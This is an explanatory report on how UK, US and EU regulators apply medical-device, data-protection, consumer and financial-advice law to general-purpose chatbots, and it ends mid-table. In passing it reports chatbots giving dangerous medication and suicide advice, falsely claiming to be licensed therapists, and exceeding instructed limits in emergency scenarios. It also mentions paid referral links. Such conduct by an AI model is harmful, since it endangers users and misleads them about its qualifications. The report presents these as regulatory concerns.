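# How existing regulators have handled general-purpose language models

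## What existing regulators are and how they act

A general-purpose language model is an AI model trained on a very large and varied body of text so that it can do many tasks in many fields. The same model can summarise an article, draft a complaint to a landlord and comment on a blood test. Most people use one through a chatbot, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini or xAI's Grok. Health, finance, private data and advertising all had their own laws and regulators long before these products existed. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, those regulators have had to work out how their laws apply to products that can discuss all of these subjects.

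Chatbots are now widely used in Britain, more by children than by adults. *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026), published in November by Ofcom, the communications regulator, puts use among adults at two thirds. Telecompaper's *Young people leading use of AI chatbots in UK* gives the exact figures as 81% of children and 64% of adults for use in the previous six months, and reports that 35% of the children who use chatbots do so daily. Ofcom surveyed 2,004 children aged 8 to 17 and their parents in August and September, according to Children of the Digital Age's *When Children Turn to AI Chatbots for More Than Homework* (2026). The 81% covers only children who go online, whose ages Telecompaper gives as 11 to 17. Among child users, 53% wanted help with schoolwork and 9% wanted company or someone to talk to. A separate Ofcom survey from the same year found that 54% of adults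 used AI tools, but it asked a different question, so the two adult figures can't be compared to measure growth.

### Two routes from a model to its users

A model can reach the public through a chatbot that its developer runs under its own name. In this case the developer is the provider, and it writes the standing instructions that shape the chatbot's replies, decides what the chatbot should refuse, sets the age limit, stores the conversations and pays for the advertisements. OpenAI does all of this for ChatGPT.

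The other route is through a deployer, an organisation such as a bank, hospital or pharmacy that puts a provider's model inside its own service. Usually the deployer pays for access over the internet. Its software sends each customer's question to the provider's computers, along with the deployer's instructions and perhaps some of its documents. The customer sees the reply under the deployer's brand and may never learn whose model wrote it. Some providers also publish "open-weight" models, which anyone can download, and a deployer can run one on its own machines without contacting the provider.

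The difference between provider and deployer matters to a regulator because the two companies know and control different things. The deployer chooses the task and knows its customers, but it had no say in the training and often cannot examine the model closely. The provider can change the model but may not know that a pharmacy's customers are asking it about heart tablets. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights complains that developers have "far too much freedom" to pass liability on to deployers, who are often weaker and worse placed to prevent harm. The committee was considering all kinds of AI, including face recognition and the profiling of prisoners, but its point applies fairly strongly to language models because a handful of providers supply a very large number of deployers.

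### Regulators and their perimeters

A sector regulator is a public authority that enforces one existing body of law. The word "sector" is used loosely, since it covers both regulators of a single industry, such as the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), and the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which oversees the use of personal data in every industry. Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* (2026) reported that at least 13 UK regulators have remits relating to AI and that none is dedicated to it.

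Other countries divide the work differently. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration regulates medical devices, while the Federal Trade Commission handles deceptive business practices and competition. Each EU member state has at least one authority that enforces the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), and a one-stop-shop rule determines which authority leads a cross-border case. The EU also adopted the AI Act in 2024, which applies alongside older laws such as the GDPR.

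Every regulator has a perimeter, the legal boundary of the products, activities or firms it may regulate. Outside that perimeter, it can issue warnings and lobby ministers, but it cannot give orders, however serious the harm.

It is much harder to tell whether a chatbot is covered by some laws than by others. The laws on medical devices, financial advice and online services each apply to a particular kind of product or activity, which legislators defined with scanners, human advisers and social networks in mind. A regulator enforcing one of these laws must first decide whether it covers the chatbot, because there is no case if the chatbot is not a device or its reply is not advice in the legal sense. Data protection, consumer protection and competition law apply to things that almost any business does. A chatbot provider clearly uses personal data, deals with the public and competes with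 other firms, so the authorities enforcing these laws can usually start by examining the provider's conduct.

Laws that bind nearly everyone, however, tend to use general words, so the regulator must work out what "fair" or "misleading" means for a model trained on text that included much of the web.

Even under a broad law, the question of whether the law applies can also come up again late in a case. In 2022 the ICO fined Clearview AI, a US company with a face-recognition database, about £7.5 million. A tribunal overturned the fine the next year, ruling that UK data protection law did not cover the company's services to foreign police and security bodies. The law firm Slaughter and May noted in June 2025 that a higher tribunal had just heard the ICO's appeal. The ICO won that October, more than three years after the fine, but the ruling decided only whether the law applied.

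### One question, several authorities

Regulators' areas of responsibility overlap, as an invented case shows. A man takes an anticoagulant, a drug that prevents blood clots, and pays for each prescription. He tells a chatbot that he is short of money and asks whether he could stop the tablets for two months and put the savings towards his credit card. The chatbot replies that a short break is usually fine and that paying off the card is a sensible priority. The medical part of the reply is dangerous because stopping an anticoagulant can lead to a stroke.

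The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates medical devices in the UK, which can include software. Whether a chatbot qualifies depends largely on its intended purpose, meaning the use its maker offers it for. If the provider offers it as a general assistant and makes no medical claims, the MHRA may have no power over its replies to health questions. A chatbot's advice on paying off a debt might interest the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), because giving such advice can be a regulated activity that requires the FCA's permission.

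The ICO has the clearest claim to jurisdiction because the man has told a company about his illness, and health information is special category data, which the law protects more strongly than most personal data. The ICO can ask what the company does with the conversation, including whether it trains later models on it, and what legal basis it has for doing so.

The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces consumer law as well as competition law, would focus mainly on what the provider had promised earlier. An advertisement that offered "a doctor in your pocket" could mislead a user even if the small print contained a disclaimer. The CMA's competition staff would have little reason to examine the chatbot's reply, but they might look at why he was using this chatbot, for instance if it was the only one that worked properly on his phone. Ofcom has a role only if the chatbot counts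 as a service under the Online Safety Act 2023, and it would be more concerned if the user were a child.

If he put the same question to an online pharmacy's assistant that runs on the same model, the General Pharmaceutical Council, which registers pharmacies in Great Britain, could hold the pharmacy to account. The MHRA would look at how the pharmacy describes its assistant, and the ICO would have to decide which of the two companies is responsible for the data. The assistant's reply could be identical in both cases. None of these authorities regulates the model itself, which critics of regulation by sector see as the system's main weakness.

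### From a first inquiry to a court

A regulator with an interest in a model's reply may not be able to act on it. Powers differ by field, but most cases go through some version of the steps below.

| Step | What the regulator does | What it can compel |
|---|---|---|
| Settle scope | Decides whether the product or firm falls inside its perimeter | Nothing yet; the firm can dispute the decision, in the end before a court |
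| Gather information | Reads complaints, tests the product, writes to the firm, issues an information order | A firm may decline to answer an ordinary letter; an information order is legally binding |
| Publish guidance or consult | Explains how it reads the law, or invites comment on a draft | Guidance normally adds no new duty, though the law behind it binds; replying to a consultation is voluntary |
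| Supervise | Questions and advises a firm over months, without a formal case | Largely voluntary, except that licensed firms such as banks must cooperate |
| Open a case | Starts a formal investigation of a named firm | Documents, data and often interviews; the firm has not yet lost anything in law |
| Prove a breach | Sets out evidence, hears the firm's defence, then decides or asks a court to decide | Nothing further until there is a decision |
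| Impose a remedy | Fines the firm, orders changes, stops a product, or accepts promises from the firm | Compliance; a firm offers promises freely, but they usually bind once the regulator has accepted them |
| Defend it in court | Answers the firm's appeal | The court can uphold, reduce or annul the remedy |

Regulators can do much of their early work without using legal powers. In its *Transparency notice* (June 2026), Ofcom announced that its researchers would set up fictional accounts for users aged 13 to 17 and watch what social media and video services showed them. It was also studying chatbots as part of its online safety duties. A regulator needs an information order to find out what a company knew about its product, what the company's own safety tests found or how many users complained, because outside tests show only what the product does. Under the Online Safety Act, a company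 that ignores such an order commits a criminal offence and can also be fined.

The UK government founded the AI Security Institute in 2023 to test advanced models. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) describes it as an internationally recognised centre of expertise but "not a regulator". The institute depends on companies' consent, and the committee warned that consent does not guarantee access to a model before release, or any action when the institute and a company disagree about the model's safety. Unlike the institute, the Information Commissioner's Office can demand documents, though it may know far less about how a model works.

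Regulators with similar powers can use them very differently. Slaughter and May's review of data protection cases contrasts two approaches. The Irish authority used supervision, working intensively with leading technology firms, including Meta, on how they train their models. The ICO held similar conversations with Meta. The Italian authority preferred enforcement, meaning formal action against a named firm. It suspended access to ChatGPT and to Replika, a "companion" chatbot, and later fined OpenAI €15 million and Replika's developer, Luka, €5 million. Supervision can change a product before it reaches anyone, but it gives outsiders little to inspect and other firms no ruling to follow. Enforcement produces a public decision, but firms can appeal, and a court later annulled the OpenAI fine.

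The Italian cases also show that the steps need not come in sequence. Some laws let a regulator order an urgent suspension during an investigation, and for a product that changes every few months, that early order may matter more than the eventual fine. Fines can still be large. The ICO can fine a company up to £17.5 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, and in online safety cases Ofcom can fine up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue.

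### Britain's decision to rely on existing regulators

In March 2023, four months after ChatGPT appeared, the UK's Conservative government published *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, a white paper (a formal statement of policy). The government chose not to create an AI regulator and instead asked existing regulators to apply five principles within their own fields. The principles are that an AI system should be safe and withstand faults and attacks; the organisations behind it should be open about its use and able to explain its results; it should treat people fairly; someone should be answerable for it; and anyone it harms should be able to challenge the outcome and have it put right.

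Ministers reasoned that risk depends on use. A chatbot that summarises a long article poses very different risks from one that gives medical advice, so they concluded that the regulator who knows the field should judge the risks. They also acknowledged that AI's uses cut across regulators' remits, and that businesses found the resulting rules uncertain and inconsistent. Their remedy was for government to do some central monitoring and coordination.

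The principles had no legal force. Ministers expected to introduce a legal duty later, requiring regulators to have "due regard" to them, unless experience showed it was unnecessary. In February 2024 ministers kept this approach and asked key regulators, including Ofcom and the CMA, to publish their plans for AI by 30 April (UK government, *UK signals step change for regulators to strengthen AI leadership*). The duty had still not been created by June 2026, when Lord Harper, a former member of the government behind the white paper, used a House of Lords debate to call for a short Act creating it (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

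Labour took office in July 2024 and promised a different approach, with binding rules for the developers of the most powerful models. It made the commitment in that month's King's Speech, which sets out a government's plans for legislation. *Part 1*, by the law firm RPC, explains that observers had expected a bill in late 2024 but that the government delayed it, apparently to stay in line with the United States, and never published a draft. By February 2026 the government's position sounded much like that of 2023. In the written answer *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the minister Kanishka Narayan told Parliament that regulation should nearly always apply where people use an AI system. In the June 2026 debate, the Labour peer Lord Watson of Invergowrie reminded ministers that the promised law had still not appeared.

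Pressure on that position grew during the autumn. In September, the Joint Committee on Human Rights called the legal landscape "patchy and confused" and asked for both an AI bill and a new regulator. The same month, a government spokesperson conceded that nobody should assume the existing framework "will always be sufficient" (Business Quarter, *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation*, 2026). Narayan, by then attending cabinet, promised to "legislate wherever necessary" in the October speech *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026). Days later, the government proposed a new clause for its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. According to Smith's *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (2026), the clause would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. This power would be a real departure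 from the 2023 design because it would apply directly to the developer, whatever field its model was used in.

Britain is still some way from a general AI law. The government wants international agreement first and hopes to use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to get it (Business Quarter, *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*, 2026). On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, said that Britain relies on sector-based oversight and rejected compulsory independent checks before release as "counter-productive" (EconoTimes, *Reynolds Says Britain Relies on Sector-Based AI Oversight*, 2026). He also argued that domestic legislation cannot slow down the most advanced AI (Corbett, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*, 2026).

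## Is a health chatbot a medical device?

Whether a product is legally a medical device depends on its intended purpose. A blood glucose meter is a device from the day it goes on sale, but a kitchen scale doesn't become one when a diabetic weighs bread on it. This rule works well for objects with a single use, but the status of a general-purpose language model depends heavily on how a company presents the model and what the company builds around it. Makers of devices that pose more than a low risk normally have to satisfy a regulator or an approved certification body before selling them, and must report serious injuries afterwards.

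### The American definition

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) starts from the definition of a device in the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. According to the FDA's *Executive Summary for the Digital Health Advisory Committee Meeting* (2025), the Act defines a device as an instrument, machine or similar article "intended for use in the diagnosis of disease or other conditions", or in curing, mitigating, treating or preventing disease. The definition also covers articles that affect the body's structure or functions without working as a drug does.

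The FDA must therefore establish a product's intended use, which means the objective intent of whoever is legally responsible for its labelling. It can infer that intent from the company's statements, the product's design and the circumstances of its distribution. An advertisement promising relief from depression is the simplest evidence, but a company can't settle the question just by printing a disclaimer. The FDA's regulation on intended use also lets the agency consider whether a company knows that people use its product for a purpose not mentioned in its labelling or advertising. However, the FDA can't find that the maker of an authorised device intends an unapproved use solely because the maker knows doctors use the device that way.

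The FDA has announced that it won't enforce its rules against certain low-risk software functions, even when they meet the definition of a medical device. This policy, called enforcement discretion, covers an app that offers patients with a psychiatric diagnosis a "skill of the day" to use when they feel anxious. The FDA sorts all devices into three classes by risk, and most of those in the lowest class need no review before sale. The maker of a moderate-risk device usually has to show that the device is as safe and effective as a similar one already on the market. If nothing similar exists, the maker can ask the FDA to classify the device as a new type, through a process called De Novo. A high-risk device needs premarket approval, which requires the maker to demonstrate safety and effectiveness without relying on a comparison to an existing device.

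### Wellness apps and tools for doctors

In December 2016 Congress removed several kinds of software from the definition of a medical device. One exclusion covers software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to diagnosing or treating disease. The FDA's *General Wellness* (2026), guidance published in January, shows how much the wording of a company's claims matters. A company may claim that its product helps people relax or manage stress, but not that it helps treat an anxiety disorder. It may also claim that an app for tracking sleep, work and exercise "may help living well with anxiety" as part of a healthy lifestyle.

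These permitted claims have different legal bases, according to a table in the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products*. The statute itself excludes software that claims only to relieve stress. Software that mentions a disease relies on the FDA's enforcement discretion, which the agency could withdraw without new legislation.

A wellness product must also be low risk. The FDA asks whether it is invasive, whether it is an implant, and whether it uses a technology that could be unsafe without specific controls. The agency's examples of products that are not low risk include lasers, tanning lamps and implants sold to improve self-image. A chatbot doesn't pose the physical risks of these products, but it can encourage a suicidal user, and the guidance offers little help in deciding whether that possibility means it is no longer low risk.

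Congress also excluded some clinical decision support, meaning software that helps health professionals make decisions about patients. The software must meet all four of these conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory tests, or patterns such as the trace from a heart monitor.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a clinical guideline.
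- It supports a health professional's decision about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
- It lets the professional check the basis for each recommendation, so that he or she does not mainly rely on the software.

The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) gives the agency's current interpretation of these conditions. According to the law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), critics of the 2022 version, including the chairman of the Senate's health committee, had argued that the FDA was adding requirements Congress never wrote. The FDA revised both this guidance and the wellness guidance on 6 January 2026 without first seeking public comment. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, considered this unusual for changes of this size.

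The revision relaxed the treatment of software that gives a doctor one recommendation instead of a list. In the corrected text of 29 January, the FDA (2026) says it will not enforce the device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the product meets the other conditions. Software for urgent decisions still does not qualify for the exclusion, because a doctor in an emergency has little time to check the advice and people under pressure rely too readily on automated suggestions.

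For less urgent decisions, the FDA recommends that makers describe in plain language how they developed the software, what data they used and how it performed in clinical studies. This is hard for a deployer, which may know little about the model's training. A company may use another method, but the doctor must still be able to review the basis for the advice.

No equivalent exclusion exists for patients. The FDA writes that software functions that give recommendations to patients or caregivers meet the definition of a device. Taken alone, that statement would cover a vast number of ordinary chatbot conversations. In practice, the FDA looks first at intended use, and it has not treated a general assistant as software for giving medical recommendations merely because people ask it for them.

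### Intended purpose in Europe and Britain

Under the EU's Medical Devices Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, the answer depends more on what the manufacturer says about its product. Software is a device if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose such as diagnosis, monitoring, prediction or treatment. Authorities identify that purpose from the label, the instructions, the sales material and the manufacturer's clinical evaluation. According to the regulation's preamble, general-purpose software isn't a device even when people use it in healthcare, and neither is software for lifestyle and well-being.

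The EU's Court of Justice had taken a similar view of the earlier directive in 2012. It held that equipment for recording electrical activity in the brain was not a medical device if the manufacturer had not intended it for medical use. A chatbot company that avoids medical claims therefore has a stronger argument in Europe than in the United States, where the regulation expressly mentions uses the manufacturer knows about.

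A company selling to doctors faces stricter rules in Europe than in the United States. The EU has no counterpart to the American exclusion for decision support, and Rule 11, its classification rule for software, puts most programs that inform diagnosis or treatment above the lowest risk class. The manufacturer then needs a certificate from a notified body, an independent organisation that checks devices. Prof. Valmed, a German language-model assistant for doctors, received one in 2025.

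The EU's coordination group for medical devices updated its software guidance in June 2025. Under the guidance, makers must check whether their software does more than store, transmit or search for data, whether it does so for the benefit of individual patients, and whether it has a medical purpose. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a wider reform of the EU's medical device regulation, including a new version of Rule 11 that would place more software in lower risk classes.

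Britain relies on its Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which derive from older EU directives and under which a product's status also depends on its manufacturer's intended purpose. The MHRA applied them to language models in March 2023. It concluded that a model is probably a device if a company develops, adapts or promotes it for a medical purpose, and is unlikely to be one if it is intended only for general purposes and its developer makes no medical claims.

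In February 2025 the MHRA issued more detailed guidance on mental health software, which considers both a product's purpose and what it does. The medical device rules would normally not cover an electronic leaflet about depression, but they would cover software that tailors treatment to a patient. Limbic Access, a chatbot that assesses people seeking NHS talking therapy, had already gained class IIa certification in 2023. In September 2025 the MHRA set up a national commission to recommend new rules for AI in healthcare.

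### The same answer in four products

Suppose a company uses one model in four products. A woman writes that her chest has felt tight for twenty minutes and her left arm aches. The model replies that she may be having a heart attack and should call an ambulance. A month later she describes weeks of low mood and poor sleep. The model replies that this looks like moderate depression and suggests a talking therapy, perhaps with an antidepressant. In the version for doctors, her doctor enters the same details and gets the same answers.

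| How the company sells the model | United States | EU and UK |
|---|---|---|
| General assistant with no medical claims | Outside regulation in practice, though the FDA could examine design and known use | Not normally a device |
| Wellness app for stress and sleep | The claims qualify as wellness; both answers probably go beyond it | Not normally a device if the maker's materials show no medical purpose |
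| Decision tool for doctors | Chest pain: a device. Depression: not a device if it meets all four conditions | A device |
| Therapy for major depression | A device that needs review before sale | A device |

The American wellness app is the least certain case. The FDA's guidance excludes products from its wellness policy if their "functionality" includes references to specific diseases or advice on treatment, and both of the model's answers contain these. However, that list follows a passage on wearable sensors, so a chatbot company could argue that it doesn't apply to chatbots. Even if the app fell outside the wellness policy, the FDA would still have to show that it was intended for a medical use before it counted as a device.

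For the doctor's tool, the answer depends on how soon the medical event is expected. The FDA treats software as a device if it uses heart-trace reports and blood results to identify patients who may be having a heart attack. But it would not regulate a tool that predicts future heart trouble from blood pressure, smoking and similar facts, unless the prediction covered the next 24 hours.

The depression answer could escape regulation only with supporting material. The FDA gives another example, a tool that ranks depression treatments using a database of clinical studies. The agency classes it as a device because the doctor can't read the full studies or see which ones best match the patient. A company could fix this by supplying the studies and explaining how they match the patient. A language model's explanation also needs checking, because the model can write a plausible reason that played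 no part in producing its recommendation.

The therapy product is a medical device because its maker says it treats a disease. The maker would have to run clinical studies before selling it, although a user could get the same words from a general-purpose assistant without anyone having reviewed them for safety.

### What the FDA's advisers recommended

The FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee held its first meeting in November 2024 to discuss generative AI, the kind of AI that produces new text or images. In its briefing, the FDA noted that a medical device may send questions to a model that isn't itself a device, and that the model's developer may change it often. The committee wanted applicants to describe the underlying model and its limits, and to report how often the device invents facts, how often it makes other errors and how serious they are. The committee thought strong monitoring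 after sale was especially important when a company couldn't get much information about another firm's model.

The committee met again on 6 November 2025 to discuss mental health. According to the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025), its chair, Ami Bhatt, began by explaining that the meeting would deal with devices for mental health conditions and would not focus on broadly available generative AI tools. Those tools are the products that most people use.

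According to the FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025), the members instead considered a hypothetical chatbot that used a language model to imitate a conversation with a human therapist. Doctors would prescribe it to adults aged 22 or over who had major depressive disorder and were not in therapy, and patients would use it alone at home.

The committee saw benefits in earlier and wider access to treatment, particularly in rural areas, but wanted a clinician to examine each patient first and agree a plan in case symptoms worsened. It also discussed a one-tap button to connect the patient to help. Trials should recruit people who resemble real patients, include what patients report, and count harmful events and missed warning signs. Members doubted that a waiting list was a suitable comparison group. Depression trials often show large placebo effects, so a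 company that compares its chatbot with no treatment can't tell whether the therapy or the attention made people feel better.

The committee asked for a label that clearly states that the chatbot is not a human therapist, gives its approved use and limits, warns against overuse, explains what happens to personal data and tells patients where to find help in a crisis. Several members wanted the company to identify the underlying model. After sale, the company should track patients' symptoms and use of the product over time and make sure that the chatbot doesn't drift from its approved purpose.

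The FDA then posed a harder case with no doctor involved. In one variation, people without a diagnosis could buy the chatbot directly, and it would both diagnose and treat them. Committee members were more comfortable with this for mild symptoms than for moderate or severe depression. They suggested that companies might need to show that an autonomous chatbot performs as well as one with human involvement, in long trials run by independent investigators. For children, they wanted developers to design a separate version for each age group. The committee only advises the FDA, so its views don't bind companies, but they give a fairly clear idea of how much evidence a therapy chatbot might need.

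At the time, the FDA had authorised more than 1,200 devices that use AI, and it stated that none was for mental health. However, Moen (2026), in *can a chatbot diagnose you?*, an article for the mental health app Veisund, counts six aids for diagnosing autism on the FDA's list of AI devices. Michelle Tarver, the director of the FDA's device centre, made the narrower claim at the meeting that none of the authorised devices used generative AI for a mental health condition.

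### What has happened since November 2025

The total has kept growing but still includes no therapy chatbot. In *Is AI Therapy FDA Approved?*, Moen (2026) counted 1,614 authorisations on the FDA's list of 4 September 2026. A digital treatment for some symptoms of schizophrenia received clearance in July, but it doesn't use conversational AI. A government spokesperson told MedTech Dive in September that the FDA had not yet authorised a generative AI device for any medical purpose.

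One therapy product has reached patients through the FDA's TEMPO pilot, which exempts selected digital health products from authorisation before sale while their makers collect data from real use. MedTech Dive reports that one participant is Limbic, whose AI voice agent provides cognitive behavioural therapy, a common talking treatment, by telephone. The FDA will learn from actual patients, but it has accepted more uncertainty at the start than a conventional review would allow.

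On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. It proposes no policy and leaves open whether its ideas would need new legal powers. One idea is to judge each function by how independently it acts and how serious an error would be. Another is "competency-based" assessment, which borrows from doctors' exams and supervision because nobody can test every question a user might ask. The FDA would still assess the finished device, but developers of general-purpose models could voluntarily give the agency confidential information about their models for device makers to rely on.

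The FDA's discussion paper on generative AI-enabled medical devices doesn't say which chatbots are devices. Covington raises this omission first in *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), and also warns that formal guidance could be months or years away. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), supported the FDA's approach to risk but insisted that the word "device" should not cover tools outside the statutory definition.

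Groups representing healthcare organisations asked the FDA to hold technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of their products, which they argued developers are best able to evaluate (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). The FDA received hundreds of comments in all (Reuter, 2026, *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*). It plans to work on guidance on clinical evidence for digital mental health devices in the current financial year.

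### Disclaimers and health features

A company can instruct its model not to act as a medical device, but the model may still act as one. Weissman and colleagues tested this in *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like decision support* (npj Digital Medicine, 2025). They gave GPT-4 and Llama-3 the FDA's conditions for decision support that isn't a device, told them to stay within those conditions, and then asked them about preventive care and about emergencies in several branches of medicine.

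GPT-4 and Llama-3 both followed the instruction in the preventive care scenarios, but in the emergency scenarios, all of GPT-4's answers and 52% of Llama-3's amounted to device-like decision support. The models are now old and the researchers used few scenarios, so the percentages can't be applied to today's chatbots. The experiment also measured the models' answers, whereas a product's legal status as a device depends on its maker's intent. Even so, the results give regulators a good reason not to accept an instruction or disclaimer as proof of what a product does.

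Providers have meanwhile added health features to their chatbots. In January 2026 OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Health, a separate part of ChatGPT where users can connect their medical records and fitness apps. These connections also give OpenAI far more health data. OpenAI said the feature was not for diagnosis or treatment, and did not initially offer it in the EU or the UK. Anthropic announced connections between Claude and health records in the same month.

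Such features give the FDA evidence of what a product is designed to do, which a plain chatbot does not. A company that builds a tool to read blood tests can expect users to ask what the results mean. But explaining a result in general terms may not amount to diagnosis, and in September MedTech Dive was still describing commercial chatbots as outside the FDA's purview.

### Claims or actual use

Judging a product by its maker's claims has practical advantages. A company can work out its duties before launch, and a regulator can check those duties by reading the product's website and instructions. People have long looked up symptoms in books and on search engines, and few would want every such source to go through clinical trials. Device review also depends on a defined use, and nobody could design a trial for everything people ask ChatGPT. Each mental health device the FDA has authorised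 is for a specific condition, such as insomnia, so a trial can measure whether it helps.

At the November 2025 meeting, Thomas Hull of Slingshot AI defended the existing wellness rules, arguing that well-designed products can help people while posing little risk. Slingshot sells Ash, a wellness chatbot for stress and relationship problems, so it had a commercial interest in the outcome. Hull's argument is still somewhat persuasive for people who would otherwise have no support.

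Critics reply that users don't keep to the categories. Diana Zuckerman, who runs a health research organisation, told the committee that someone with mild problems can quickly reach a crisis, so the line between wellness and treatment is unsafe. William Agnew, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, cited a study in which nearly a quarter of language model users had used one for mental health. Agnew and a colleague also presented evidence that models can reinforce delusions and give dangerous answers about suicide, and that some chatbots falsely claim to be licensed therapists. Such a claim could be evidence of intended use, but device law is harder to apply to a harmful answer from an assistant that makes no medical claim. US states have used other laws to bring cases over harm to minors.

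The claims test can also penalise the more careful company. Woebot Health, which spent years developing a scripted therapy chatbot, closed its app in June 2025. Its founder, Alison Darcy, largely blamed the cost and difficulty of meeting the FDA's requirements. Makers of general assistants faced no such requirements, and their products remained available to the same users. The test therefore gives companies a reason to keep their claims vague and avoid the studies that would show whether their products work.

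American law already allows a position between the two. The FDA could treat a health feature as a device because of its design and known use, without treating the rest of the assistant as one. It has rejected a company's label before. In July 2025 it sent Whoop a warning letter about a blood pressure feature for its wristband, which Whoop sold as a wellness product. The FDA argued that estimating blood pressure is inherently linked to diagnosing disease. Six months later, its new wellness guidance allowed wristbands to report blood pressure as wellness products, provided that the maker had validated the readings and made no medical claims.

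The FDA would also need a way to judge a chatbot's open-ended advice, and its competency-based idea could help. But Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some lawyers question the agency's authority over devices that can perform a doctor's duties. In the United States, the states license doctors, so if a chatbot passed an exam modelled on a medical licensing exam, the FDA and state medical boards could dispute which of them should supervise it.

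## Does a chatbot give regulated financial advice?

UK financial law regulates businesses according to what they do, whereas medical device law looks mainly at a product's intended purpose. Under the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, a business that carries on a regulated activity in the UK, such as advising on investments, needs authorisation or an exemption. Operating without either is a criminal offence. Mills (2026), in *AI and the future of retail financial services*, a review for the FCA, points out that the rule applies equally to a bank, a technology firm "or even a dentist". Whether it applies to OpenAI or Google therefore depends on whether their chatbots' replies count as advice, not on their being software companies.

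### Where information becomes advice

The chapter *Advising on Investments* (2004), from the order that lists regulated activities, covers advice to an investor or potential investor on the merits of buying or selling "a particular investment". Ministers have since amended the wording, but the basic test still requires advice about a particular investment.

The FCA's *PERG 8.28 Advice or information*, part of its manual on which activities it regulates, distinguishes advice from information. Information consists of facts and figures, such as share prices or a comparison of the risks of two funds. Advice needs an element of opinion and amounts to recommending a course of action. Facts can also become advice if someone selects them in a way that involves a value judgment and tends to influence the customer's decision. The FCA asks whether an impartial observer, knowing the rules and the context,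 would conclude that the customer could reasonably have understood the statement as advice.

Two points in this guidance are awkward for chatbots. Telling a customer that an investment is a very good buy "but it is your decision" can still be advice. The FCA also regards any response to an investor who asks for a recommendation as likely to be advice, and people often ask chatbots for recommendations.

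Many chatbot replies aren't regulated advice because they don't concern a particular investment. According to the FCA's *PERG 8.29 Advice must relate to the merits*, "buy the ABC investment", "do not buy it" and "buy either ABC or DEF" all meet this requirement. Telling someone to put more of their savings into shares normally doesn't, because it doesn't steer them towards or away from any particular investment. People in the industry call this kind of help guidance.

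Since January 2018, most authorised firms have been treated as giving regulated investment advice only when they make a personal recommendation. A personal recommendation presents a particular investment as suitable for the customer or is based on the customer's circumstances. The older, wider definition still applies to unauthorised businesses, so on paper an unauthorised chatbot provider has less freedom to comment on a named fund than a bank has.

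Newspapers and regularly updated news services are excluded from the rules on financial advice if their main purpose is not to give investment advice or lead people to trade. A private reply to one person's question fits that exclusion poorly.

A statement that isn't advice can still be an illegal financial promotion. The FCA explains in its manual that section 21 of the Act bars an unauthorised person from communicating, in the course of business, an invitation or inducement to engage in investment activity. The ban does not apply if an authorised firm has approved the content or an exemption covers it. A neutral explanation of how share funds work is neither an invitation nor an inducement. A reply looks much more like an inducement if it urges the user to open an account with one broker and includes a link for which the broker pays the chatbot's provider. Mills warns that paid placement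 and referral deals could become established in chatbots before oversight adapts.

### What a customer loses outside the perimeter

An authorised firm must follow the Consumer Duty, a set of FCA rules in force since July 2023. The rules require the firm to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. This includes designing products that meet customers' needs, charging a fair price for the value they get, communicating so that they can make informed decisions, and supporting them afterwards.

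A customer unhappy with the firm's response to a complaint can go to the Financial Ombudsman Service for free. The ombudsman decides what is fair and reasonable and can award more than £400,000. The decision binds the firm if the customer accepts it. If the firm has gone out of business, the Financial Services Compensation Scheme (FSCS) can pay up to £85,000 for bad investment advice. Neither body compensates people just because an investment fell in value.

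Someone who relies on an unregulated chatbot has none of these protections. General consumer law still applies to misleading claims, but the user would have to persuade the provider to pay or sue.

### The same answer from three sources

Suppose a woman has £20,000 in savings and a mortgage at 4.5%. She asks whether to put the money into shares or pay off part of the mortgage. Repaying would save her about £900 in interest in the first year, with no investment risk. Shares might earn more over twenty years, but if she had to sell after a 30% fall she would lose £6,000.

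Suppose a borrower asks a chatbot whether to overpay her mortgage or invest, and it tells her to invest because shares have usually beaten her mortgage rate over long periods. The answer leaves out whether she has emergency savings and whether her lender charges for early repayment. Even so, it probably isn't regulated investment advice, because "shares" are not a particular investment. Advice on paying off debts can be a separate regulated activity, called debt counselling, but it is less clear how far that applies to a borrower who is up to date with her payments and considering overpaying.

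She then asks which fund to buy. The answer names one global share fund as suitable for someone of her age and income. This is a recommendation of a particular investment based on her circumstances.

| Who answers | Duties | Redress for a bad answer |
|---|---|---|
| General chatbot | In the FCA's view, no duties as a financial adviser; general consumer and data protection law apply | A complaint to the provider or a court claim; no ombudsman or FSCS |
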